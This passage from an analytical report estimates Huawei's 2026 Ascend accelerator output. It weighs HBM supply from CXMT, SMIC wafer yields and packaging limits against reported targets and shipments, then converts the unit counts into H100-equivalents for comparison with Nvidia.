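1. It treats each figure in the forecast as the rate reached at the end of the year. CXMT would therefore run at 30,000 wspm only in December 2026, having started the year at 5,000.
2. It allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026.
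3. It deducts the memory lost to poor yields.
4. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. It adds all the HBM from XMC, a smaller manufacturer that it assumes makes a tenth as much as CXMT.
5. It divides the total by 96 GB per accelerator.

The result is about 240,000 950DTs. The first two steps, which account for timing, cut the estimate to a quarter. Without them, 30,000 wafers a month for twelve months would give nearly a million chips.

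Those twelve months would total 360,000 wafers, and a quarter of that is 90,000. Huawei's share plus XMC's output is about 76,000 wafers, which works out to roughly three finished accelerators per memory wafer. A logic wafer in the running example supplies 20. By this rough measure, even the smaller version of the 950DT uses more than six times as much memory wafer as logic wafer.

The figure of 240,000 may be too high. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-high HBM3 steadily, and the reports since then describe samples and small batches. However, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first computing cluster built with 950DTs began operating in November. The project cost 1 billion yuan, which would buy at most 4,000 accelerators at current prices.

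### The running example with memory included

At an 80% packaging yield, producing 240,000 finished 950DTs takes enough memory for 300,000. The 10,000 wspm of logic supplies enough dies for 3 million. The next table shows how 950DT output changes when one quantity changes and the rest stay the same. All figures are accelerators per year, after packaging losses.

| Change | Logic is enough for | Memory is enough for | Finished 950DTs |
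|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Die yield doubles from 35% to 70% | 4.8 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Memory yield doubles from 25% to 50% | 2.4 million | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Packaging yield rises from 80% to 90% | 2.7 million | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Memory supply grows tenfold | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |

Doubling die yield adds no 950DTs, because the 300,000 sets of memory limit output. Huawei could make just as many with a tenth of the logic wafers, since 1,000 wspm would supply enough dies for that memory.

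Logic becomes the limit again once Huawei has enough memory for 3 million accelerators a year. That is 288 million GB, or 12 million stacks of 24 GB. Every year, Huawei would need almost as many stacks as China bought for its entire foreign stockpile, and they would have to be larger than the stockpiled ones.

CXMT's planned growth could make that possible around 2028. If CXMT's HBM wafer production grows as forecast and Huawei's share falls to 65%, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have enough memory that year for about 1.5 million 96 GB accelerators at today's yields, or about 3 million if yields doubled. At that point, 10,000 wspm of logic would no longer be enough.

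But Huawei plans to use more memory in each accelerator. Its next model, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 with 288 GB, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT, so memory for 3 million of those would equip only 1 million 960DTs.

### How the 950PR avoids HBM

Running a finished model takes two stages. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Prefill makes much better use of each read from memory, because reading the weights once serves thousands of tokens.

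Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. It has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its memory delivers 1.6 TB a second instead of 4 TB. If Epoch AI is right that this memory resembles the LPDDR in phones, CXMT can supply it easily. LPDDR and standard computer memory already make up nearly all its sales. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT has also put a new generation of DRAM into mass production, including two LPDDR5X chips.

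Epoch AI's estimate implies about 375 GB of usable HBM per wafer. If an ordinary DRAM wafer gives three times as much memory, making 750,000 950PRs with 128 GB each would take roughly 9,000 wafers a month, or 3% of CXMT's capacity.

Epoch AI's inference could be wrong, because Huawei calls both memories HBM. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes that Huawei has not disclosed how or where either is made. If the 950PR's memory is a cheaper form of stacked DRAM, its production may compete with that of the 950DT's memory for the same stacking equipment.

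The 950PR's slower memory limits its decode speed. With 80 GB of weights, it could generate at most 20 tokens a second for one user, compared with 50 for the 950DT. An operator can serve many users at once, so that the accelerator reads the weights once for the whole group, but it also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Those records fill the memory and take up bandwidth, so serving larger groups recovers only part of the lost throughput.

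Prefill and decode are complements too. A prompt processed by a 950PR is useless until an accelerator generates the answer. Operators can pair 950PRs with 950DTs, 910Cs or Nvidia devices, but the right ratio depends on the workload. Summarising long documents is mostly prefill. A model that reasons at length before answering spends much more time on decode, so extra 950PRs would help much less.

### Can developers train models without HBM?

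Some commentators argue that China could also train models on accelerators without HBM. They reason that pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, resembles prefill because the accelerator processes many tokens together in both.

The numbers support this for pretraining. The 950PR can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, each one byte long. Its memory supplies 1.6 TB a second, so it has to perform 625 operations per byte read to stay busy. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the accelerator needs to process at least 313 tokens per pass, and pretraining provides thousands.

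Nvidia's H100 has roughly twice the arithmetic throughput and twice the memory bandwidth of a 950PR, so it needs a similar number of operations per byte, about 590 at the same precision. The 950PR's memory is therefore about as well matched to its logic as the H100's. Developers have trained many large models on H100s, so bandwidth alone shouldn't prevent pretraining on 950PRs. They would need about twice as many accelerators as with H100s, and links and software good enough to make them work together.

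The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily after pretraining. The model writes many attempts at a problem, which is decode, then a grader scores them and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Patel and colleagues therefore consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models, and they also consider it unsuitable for running models at large scale. Huawei seems to pair the two workloads as well, since the "DT" in 950DT stands for decode and training.

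Developers could still divide the work by generating the attempts on accelerators with HBM and updating the weights on 950PRs, which would let a fixed supply of HBM support more training. But a developer that trained a model entirely on 950PRs would want HBM for reinforcement learning, and more of it to serve the finished model to users.

### Wafers or memory?

Both Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis identify HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's output. In July 2026, the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES published Liang and Li's commentary on 15 designers competing for SMIC's limited capacity. The commentary compares SMIC's wafers with China's ability to design chips, not with memory, so it doesn't contradict the HBM finding. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026), which DIGITIMES published in October, links CXMT's decision to start production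 at low yield to China's memory shortage.

Part of the remaining disagreement is between claims about different products. For the 950DT, the evidence that memory is the limit is strong. According to Peddie, Huawei has asked potential customers for the 960DT to supply their own HBM. Huawei would have little reason to do this if it lacked the logic dies to go with the memory, though it may also want customers to bear the cost and legal risk of buying HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

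Prices are even better evidence. Reuters reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed. The 950PR sells for a little over 80,000 yuan. Both use the same logic dies and differ mainly in their memory, yet the 950DT costs some 170,000 yuan more. Even if it carries the full 144 GB, that difference is about $175 per gigabyte. Huawei may be adding a large margin because the 950DT can train models, but it can charge that margin only while such accelerators are scarce.

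The 950PR's price has also risen by about 30% since the start of the year. That could mean logic dies are scarce too, but it could also reflect the cost of the chip's 128 GB of memory, since even ordinary DRAM has become much more expensive. More wafers or a higher die yield could raise 950PR output, provided Huawei can find buyers. A 20% increase in good dies could raise 950PR output by 20% without adding any 950DTs.

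The shortages also differ between designers. Huawei has priority for SMIC's wafers, while smaller companies depend on what the government leaves them, so wafers may limit a smaller designer in a year when memory limits Huawei. Memory is a problem for smaller designers too. Cambricon's new 690 carries 196 GB of HBM3, according to a brokerage note cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. If Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM, all the other designers combined would have enough for only about 35,000 such accelerators in 2026. Cambricon almost certainly depends on foreign HBM, which Reuters' sources say can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

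Company statements rarely separate the two shortages. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30%*, writes that Cambricon's recent sales missed expectations "as chip supply tightened", which could refer to either shortage. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that production capacity was too tight to meet even domestic demand, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN (2026) in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*. Huawei also cut the planned size of its largest Ascend 960 system from 15,488 accelerators to 4,096, and experts quoted by SETN blamed shortages of both manufacturing capacity and HBM.

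The limit changes over time. Until 2025, Huawei had a large stock of foreign HBM and SMIC was still increasing production, so dies were the more likely limit. Since then, the stock has shrunk while SMIC's output has grown. For Huawei's most capable accelerators in 2026 and 2027, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis make the stronger case, which is that memory is the limit. By 2028, dies could be the limit again, particularly if Huawei responds to the memory shortage by pairing more logic with each gigabyte of memory.

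### Packaging as a third possible limit

Packaging could also run short, and nobody has published an estimate of China's packaging capacity as detailed as those for SMIC's and CXMT's production capacity. Epoch AI assumes that memory will be the input that limits production through 2028, and warns that its figures are upper limits if packaging or logic becomes the tighter constraint during that period.

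Past output suggests packaging isn't limiting 950DT production yet. Huawei shipped more than 600,000 910Cs in 2025, each with two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Its packaging partners should therefore be able to assemble 300,000 sets of 950DT parts, with half as many stacks in each. The 950PRs need packaging too, but if their memory sits farther from the logic dies, they don't need the densest wiring. Packaging firms also have easier access to foreign equipment. Epoch AI finds that US controls leave out most of the machines that align and bond dies or wafers.

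Packaging yield matters now because each failed package destroys scarce HBM. Raising the yield from 80% to 90% would add 30,000 950DTs a year, the same gain as 12.5% more HBM. Improving yield could be easier for Huawei than persuading CXMT to give up profitable DRAM production for HBM.

A packaging shortage could also look like a memory shortage. CXMT relies partly on outside firms to stack its HBM, and Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for this work. These two companies also assemble finished processors. If they lacked machines or skilled engineers for stacking, accelerator designers would get too little HBM, even if CXMT made enough good DRAM dies.

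Packaging is more likely to become a separate limit when memory supply improves. Assembling 3 million sets of parts a year would take nearly four times as many packages as Huawei's partners assembled for the 910C in 2025. Huawei also plans to put more silicon in each package. If a later accelerator had twice as many parts, with the same risk of failure per part as today, an 80% packaging yield would fall to 64%.

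## Production targets, forecasts and output

Published figures for Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Some were wrong, and many measure different things. News reports often leave out what was measured.

### From target to shipment

A target is what a company intends to make. It may depend on wafers or memory the company hasn't secured, and a high target can help the company win customers and support its requests to officials for more foundry capacity. A forecast is an outsider's estimate based on assumptions about yield and memory. Output can mean the wafers a foundry started, the good dies it made, the accelerators a packaging firm finished, or the units that reached customers. Because the cycle time is long, wafers started in one year may become accelerators in the next.

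Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025, enough for almost 1.5 million accelerators, a third of them single-die 910Bs. They estimated that Huawei could have finished 1.175 million accelerators if it had memory for every die. A packaging yield of 80% would explain the difference between those two accelerator figures. Because memory was short, they forecast shipments of only 805,000. A headline about Huawei's "chips" in 2025 could refer to any of these figures.

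### Why 1.6 million dies is fewer than a million accelerators

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays the report, adds that the projections include dies already in stock and Huawei's own yield estimates. Because the 1.6 million includes existing stock, it is not a forecast of how many dies SMIC would make in 2026.

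Each 910C has two logic dies, so 600,000 of them use 1.2 million. The remaining 400,000 dies would be enough for another 200,000 two-die accelerators or 400,000 single-die ones. The total would be 800,000 to 1 million accelerators if packaging never fails. At an 80% packaging yield, the 910Cs alone would use 1.5 million dies, and the total would fall below 700,000 accelerators.

According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal has since reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is a much larger plan than the one Bloomberg reported, although the number is slightly lower, because Bloomberg's figure counts dies. If each Ascend has two logic dies, as in Epoch AI's own estimate of 1.5 million accelerators, Huawei would need 3 million good dies, or 3.75 million allowing for packaging losses, which is more than twice Bloomberg's figure.

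The switch to smaller dies could explain much of the increase. At the defect density in the running example, producing 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size takes about 114,000 wafers. The same number of wafers would produce 5.7 million Ascend 950 dies.

### Huawei's record

The market research firm IDC provides the most useful figures for testing the 2025 forecasts. It estimated that Huawei shipped 812,000 accelerators that year, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展*, a Chinese report on Huawei's plans.

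| Year | Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | Ascends shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | 200,000 at most | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Forecast of production capacity |
| 2025 | About 300,000 | Bloomberg, Sept 2025 | Expected output of 910Cs only |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | Forecast of shipments, 653,000 of them 910Cs |
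| 2025 | 812,000 | IDC, 2026 | Shipments, estimated afterwards |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | Patel and colleagues, Sept 2025 | Forecast of 910Cs using only Chinese HBM |
| 2026 | About 600,000 | Bloomberg, Sept 2025 | Planned output of 910Cs |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Bloomberg, Sept 2025 | Planned dies, including stock |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Ascends Huawei expects to ship |
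| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI, 2026 | Median estimate of production |

The forecast of 805,000 for 2025 was within 1% of IDC's later estimate. Patel and colleagues published it in September, when the year's output was not especially hard to forecast. With an eight-month cycle time, SMIC had already started nearly all the wafers that could become accelerators by December.

The Commerce Department's forecast was much less accurate. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed its export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year. Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark", and IDC's count is four times as high. That figure might be defensible as an estimate of accelerators made entirely from new Chinese dies, since Huawei had a large stock of foreign ones, but it was far too low as a forecast of how many accelerators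 Chinese customers would receive.

Bloomberg's figure for the 910C, which implies about 300,000 in 2025, is harder to judge. It is less than half of what Patel and colleagues expected, and IDC's total doesn't show how many of Huawei's accelerators were 910Cs. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems with 384 910Cs each, or at least 384,000 in total, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Some of those systems date from 2026, so both estimates for 2025 remain possible.

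Xu Zhijun, the rotating chairman quoted earlier, told reporters that those 1,000 systems used the Ascend 910C, according to a Chinese transcript of the session, 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026). Some reports, including 董's *华为全联接大会*, wrongly say they contain the newer Ascend 950. Huawei showed a 950 system with 1,024 accelerators in July 2026, so 1,000 of those would hold more than a million.

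Patel and colleagues' forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators for 2026 is still close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, if both count only accelerators with Chinese HBM. They also predicted, more broadly, that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. That prediction looks likely to be wrong, mainly because Huawei released the 950PR, which uses a different kind of memory.

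### How far TSMC's dies could have stretched

According to Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei's shipments grew by 59% from 2024 to 2025. This is not good evidence of growth in Chinese production, because Huawei had about 2.9 million dies from TSMC as well as those made by SMIC. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

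The two figures are consistent. At $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies of the 910C's size. A yield of 72%, plausible for a process that TSMC had been running for years, would leave 2.9 million good dies.

Huawei's shipments would have used these dies at roughly the following rate:

1. If all 507,000 accelerators shipped in 2024 were single-die 910Bs, they contained 507,000 dies.
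2. The 653,000 910Cs forecast for 2025 contained about 1.31 million dies, and the other 152,000 accelerators one each. That adds 1.46 million.
3. The two years' accelerators therefore contained about 2 million dies. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million to make them.

TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in both years, with about 400,000 dies left over. Some of the 2024 accelerators were 910Cs, but even if nearly half were, the number of dies needed would rise only to about 2.8 million.

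SMIC made Ascend dies in this period, and Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026. Shipments could have grown by 59% without any growth in SMIC's output, so we can't tell from shipments alone how much SMIC contributed.

Replacing the stock of 2.9 million 910C dies would have taken a large part of China's advanced capacity. At 14 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 207,000 wafers, or 17,000 a month for a year. Nikkei's sources put the whole country's advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026. With half the defect density, SMIC would have needed about 7,000 a month.

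The 2026 figures should be better evidence of Chinese production, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 950 to rely much more on SMIC than earlier Ascends did. Its estimate includes 1.07 million 950s, which would require about 2.7 million dies, allowing for packaging losses. If Huawei ships that many, SMIC's contribution will have grown faster than the total number of Ascends, because the earlier totals included chips made with TSMC dies.

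### What Huawei is making in 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory available for each product:

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Huawei's reported plan, with memory that CXMT could supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile, with an allowance for smuggling |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000 and smuggled HBM for 80,000 |

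Half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000, is a Huawei target. Epoch AI took it from a Tom's Hardware report of what Huawei planned to ship, and checked only that CXMT made enough suitable memory. The total's agreement with the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million is weaker support than it appears, because both numbers depend partly on Huawei's plans.

Xu's comments in October suggest shipments will be lower. He said the volume of 950PRs on the market was "not large" so far, and that Huawei was still testing its 950DT systems. He expected to supply them in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Packaging firms could still finish 320,000 950DTs by December, but customers won't have received most of them. Without the 950DTs, Epoch AI's mix would come to 1.18 million accelerators. If Huawei also shipped only half the planned 950PRs, the total would be about 800,000, roughly the same as in 2025.

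However, "not large" is vague, and Xu may have meant small compared with demand. He also said that Huawei was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerators based on its 950 system. The completed cluster would use about a quarter of the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. 腾讯科技 reported in September that one unnamed Chinese supplier could ship more than a million accelerators in 2026.

Huawei's revenue forecast gives another rough estimate of its 2026 shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that the company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's shipment figure gives about $9,200 per accelerator. At that average, $12 billion would mean 1.3 million accelerators in 2026.

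Huawei's $12 billion revenue forecast doesn't fit Epoch AI's full mix very well. At the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed for a 950DT, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other 1.18 million accelerators. But Huawei based its forecast on orders for the 950PR, so it may have counted few 950DTs. Dividing the whole $12 billion among the 1.18 million gives about $10,200 each, close to what the 950PR sold for before and after its price rose. The forecast may also include sales of servers and networking, which would mean fewer accelerators.

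Shipments in 2026 therefore seem more likely to be about 1.2 million than 1.5 million, though production could be closer to 1.5 million. Either would be an increase on 2025.

### Cambricon and the other designers

Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Up to 300,000 would be its most advanced products, the 590 and 690. JP Morgan has forecast 300,000 to 350,000 in total.

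IDC estimates that Cambricon shipped about 116,000 accelerators in 2025. Reaching 300,000, the lower end of JP Morgan's forecast, would require growth of about 160%, and reaching 500,000 would require more than 300%.

JP Morgan's range is more plausible, because Cambricon has low yields and Huawei gets priority for wafers and Chinese HBM. The 590 may need less memory than the 690, but Cambricon could hardly make 300,000 of the two chips combined without a lot of foreign HBM.

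Cambricon is publicly traded, so outsiders can compare its targets with its published accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon's revenue grew fourteenfold in the September quarter of 2025 and that it had returned to profit. The accounts are good evidence of demand and actual sales, but revenue can grow much faster than the number of accelerators sold if the company shifts to more expensive products.

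IDC estimates that Chinese designers shipped about 1.65 million accelerators in 2025. Huawei accounted for almost half of them. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, while Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each.

That total doesn't measure the output of Chinese foundries, because Huawei used dies made by TSMC, and Baidu's chip business, Kunlunxin, has been a Samsung customer. Accelerators also vary widely in size and memory, so Cambricon and Kunlunxin may have used very different amounts of silicon to ship the same number of accelerators.

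### The September 2026 roadmap

At its annual conference in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, Huawei brought forward its next accelerators. Its roadmap from a year earlier had scheduled the whole 960 series for the fourth quarter of 2027. The new plan was to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to 财经网's account of the keynote, *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) gives the same dates and attributes them to David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen.

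An earlier launch is evidence that the design work has gone well, but it doesn't increase the supply of wafers or memory, and customers may wait months for complete systems. 董 reports that air-cooled 960 systems will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the fourth. The delay can be long. The 950PR was in mass production by the first quarter of 2026, but Xu still called its volume modest in October.

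In September 2025, Huawei announced a 960 SuperPoD, a system of 15,488 accelerators connected so closely that they can work as one machine. The one it presented a year later has 4,096 accelerators.

The experts quoted by SETN compared the new system's 4,096 accelerators with Huawei's plan and blamed shortages for the difference. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presented 4,096 as an increase from 1,024 in the previous generation. The lower figure was for a 950 system that Huawei had shown, which also fell short of its original plan of up to 8,192 accelerators.

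The limited supply of memory gives the experts' explanation some support. A system of 15,488 accelerators, with 288 GB in each 960DT, would need about 5.6 million GB of HBM, including packaging losses. The Chinese HBM that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei for 2026 would be enough for only five such systems, or about 20 systems of 4,096 accelerators each. Smaller systems let Huawei divide the limited supply among more customers.

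Huawei's reduction of its maximum system size to 4,096 accelerators is weak evidence of a shortage. A smaller maximum doesn't by itself reduce the number of accelerators Huawei sells, because customers can buy several systems and connect them. 财经网 reports that Huawei's new design supports clusters of up to 512,000 accelerators, or a million with a different network layout. There are also engineering reasons to stop at 4,096. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't give every accelerator in a system of thousands a full-speed connection to every other, so it has to add layers of switches, which can become congested.

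Xu's statements are stronger evidence. In October he repeated that Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand, and said it therefore had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He said Huawei was supplying all it could make and wanted its suppliers to expand faster. The recent price rises support his account. Companies like to advertise strong demand, but Huawei also has reason to reassure customers that it can deliver.

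When reporters asked which part of production was the bottleneck, Xu didn't name one. He said China had essentially the same shortages as the rest of the world, including memory and the optical modules that connect accelerators over fibre. He expected global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and Chinese supply perhaps somewhat later.

Huawei's September announcement gave dates for 2027 but no volumes. Extending Epoch AI's method by a year suggests that CXMT could supply Huawei with enough HBM in 2027 for about 900,000 accelerators with 96 GB each, assuming today's yields. If Huawei used it all for 960DTs, which each need three times as much, it would have enough for only 300,000. Epoch AI's 2026 mix includes 750,000 accelerators with HBM, so Huawei could receive several times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026 and still ship fewer accelerators with HBM.

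## From accelerator counts to usable compute

Nvidia's B300 can do up to seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950PR, but each counts as one accelerator. To compare output between companies or years, analysts therefore convert accelerator counts into a common measure of compute.

### H100-equivalents and TPP

An accelerator's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its peak arithmetic rate divided by that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI uses the rate for an 8-bit number format. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second in that format and an Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so the 950 counts as 0.5 H100e. The older 910C has no hardware for the format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates. The 910C reaches 780 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and the H100 reaches 989 trillion, so the 910C counts as 0.8 H100e.

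US export rules use a similar quantity, total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, because an accelerator can typically do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either format, the 910C about 12,500 and the 950 about 8,000.

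Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 therefore convert like this:

- 1.07 million 950s at 0.505 H100e each make 540,000.
- 430,000 910Cs at 0.79 each make 340,000.
- The total is 880,000 H100e.

That total may be slightly high. Lockwood, who maintains a reference page on Ascend specifications, lists two versions of the 950PR, one with 32 of its 36 cores working (0.46 H100e) and one with 28 (0.41 H100e). If every 950PR were the 28-core version, the total would be about 810,000.

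These versions also suggest that Huawei sells dies with a few faulty cores, which would make the running example's 35% yield too low. If 74% of dies were sellable, as in the earlier example with two spare cores, a wafer would supply about 42 finished accelerators instead of 20.

The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the kind of work. Arithmetic rates are peaks, in trillions of operations a second.

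| Accelerator | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 780 | – | – | 3.2 TB/s | 0.79 |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 1.6 TB/s | 0.46 |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 4 TB/s | 0.52 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 8 TB/s | 2.3 |

The B300 is 6.7 times as fast as the 950DT with 4-bit numbers, which operators use to run some models, but 4.1 times as fast with the 16-bit numbers common in training. The B300's memory is twice as fast as the 950DT's.

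H100e and TPP leave out memory bandwidth, so the 950PR and 950DT score almost the same although the 950DT can generate tokens 2.5 times as fast. They also exclude the network between accelerators, the accelerators' electricity use, and how much of the peak rate the software achieves.

### Why units can grow faster than compute

Huawei is making more accelerators in 2026 than in 2025, but they are weaker on average. If a single-die 910B counts as half a 910C, the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2025 equal about 576,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 86% higher in units and 53% higher in compute. If Huawei ships none of the 950DTs in that estimate this year, the increases are 47% in units and 25% in compute.

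Although the 950 is weaker than the 910C, it provides more compute per SMIC wafer. In the running example, a wafer supplies 20 finished 950s, equivalent to about 10 H100e. With dies the size of the 910C's, it supplies five or six accelerators, equivalent to 4.4 H100e. At 10,000 wafers a month, 950 production could reach 1.2 million H100e a year. With Chinese HBM for only 240,000 950DTs, it would be 120,000 H100e.

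### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators as Huawei, and each provides nearly seven times as much compute, so Huawei's total compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, that share reaches 6%.

Epoch AI's projections for later years depend heavily on where Huawei gets its memory:

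| Year and memory supply | Huawei, H100e | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Just under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 1% estimate for 2028 is a baseline for what Chinese HBM can support. It excludes accelerators like the 950PR, which could add a lot. It also assumes that CXMT expands as forecast, that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM, and that Nvidia gets 44% of the world's. Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausible, since the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion.

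Scarce memory should explain most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 weaker accelerators should explain almost as much of it as memory does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and to pair each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute. By 2028, it expects those ratios to be 11 and 9, which would shrink the gap from about 200-fold to 100-fold. The ninefold estimate is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 accelerator will have.

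The scenario for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with eight times the 4-bit performance of the 950.

That scenario needs a lot of logic as well as memory. If performance grows in line with the number of transistors, 12–18 million H100e would take roughly 70,000 to 120,000 logic wafers a month at the running example's yields, even on SMIC's next two processes. China as a whole was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month at the start of 2026. Better yields would reduce the requirement, but a shortage of logic wafers could well limit Huawei before it used all that memory.

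Huawei's new roadmap has made one of Epoch AI's comparisons out of date. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best accelerator to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That matches the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2,000 trillion. The Ascend 960DT, now due in the first quarter of 2027, should reach about 4,000 trillion, which would halve the ratio.

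The 960PR could narrow the gap further in the third quarter. According to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), the chip's 4-bit performance is twice what was expected. That would be about 8,000 trillion operations per second, which would reduce the gap to a little over fourfold. The gain may not extend to training, which mostly uses numbers longer than 4 bits, and a faster design does not increase Huawei's supply of memory for building the chips.

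### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a similar comparison in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 accelerators in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles each number.

In the high case, Huawei's compute is 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3% and falls to 1%.

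McGuire's high case and Epoch AI both arrive at 4% for 2026, but they use different figures for Huawei and Nvidia. McGuire's high case has 2 million Ascends, worth about 1.3 million H100e, so Nvidia's output would have to be around 30 million H100e for the share to be 4%. Epoch AI estimates fewer Ascends and 23 million H100e for Nvidia. Its Huawei total of 880,000 H100e falls between McGuire's two cases, which are about 650,000 and 1.3 million.

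McGuire assumes Nvidia's production grows by a fixed 50% a year, while Epoch AI limits both companies' production by their memory supply. McGuire's estimate for Nvidia therefore reaches roughly 100 million H100e in 2027, a year earlier than Epoch AI's. Both estimates cover only one company on each side. McGuire argues that including other firms would widen the gap, partly because Google makes millions of its own accelerators.

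McGuire also takes the 950's lower TPP as a possible sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful accelerators. That may be right, but Huawei gets more than twice as much compute from each wafer this way, so a sensible designer short of good dies would make the same choice.

### Counting memory bandwidth instead

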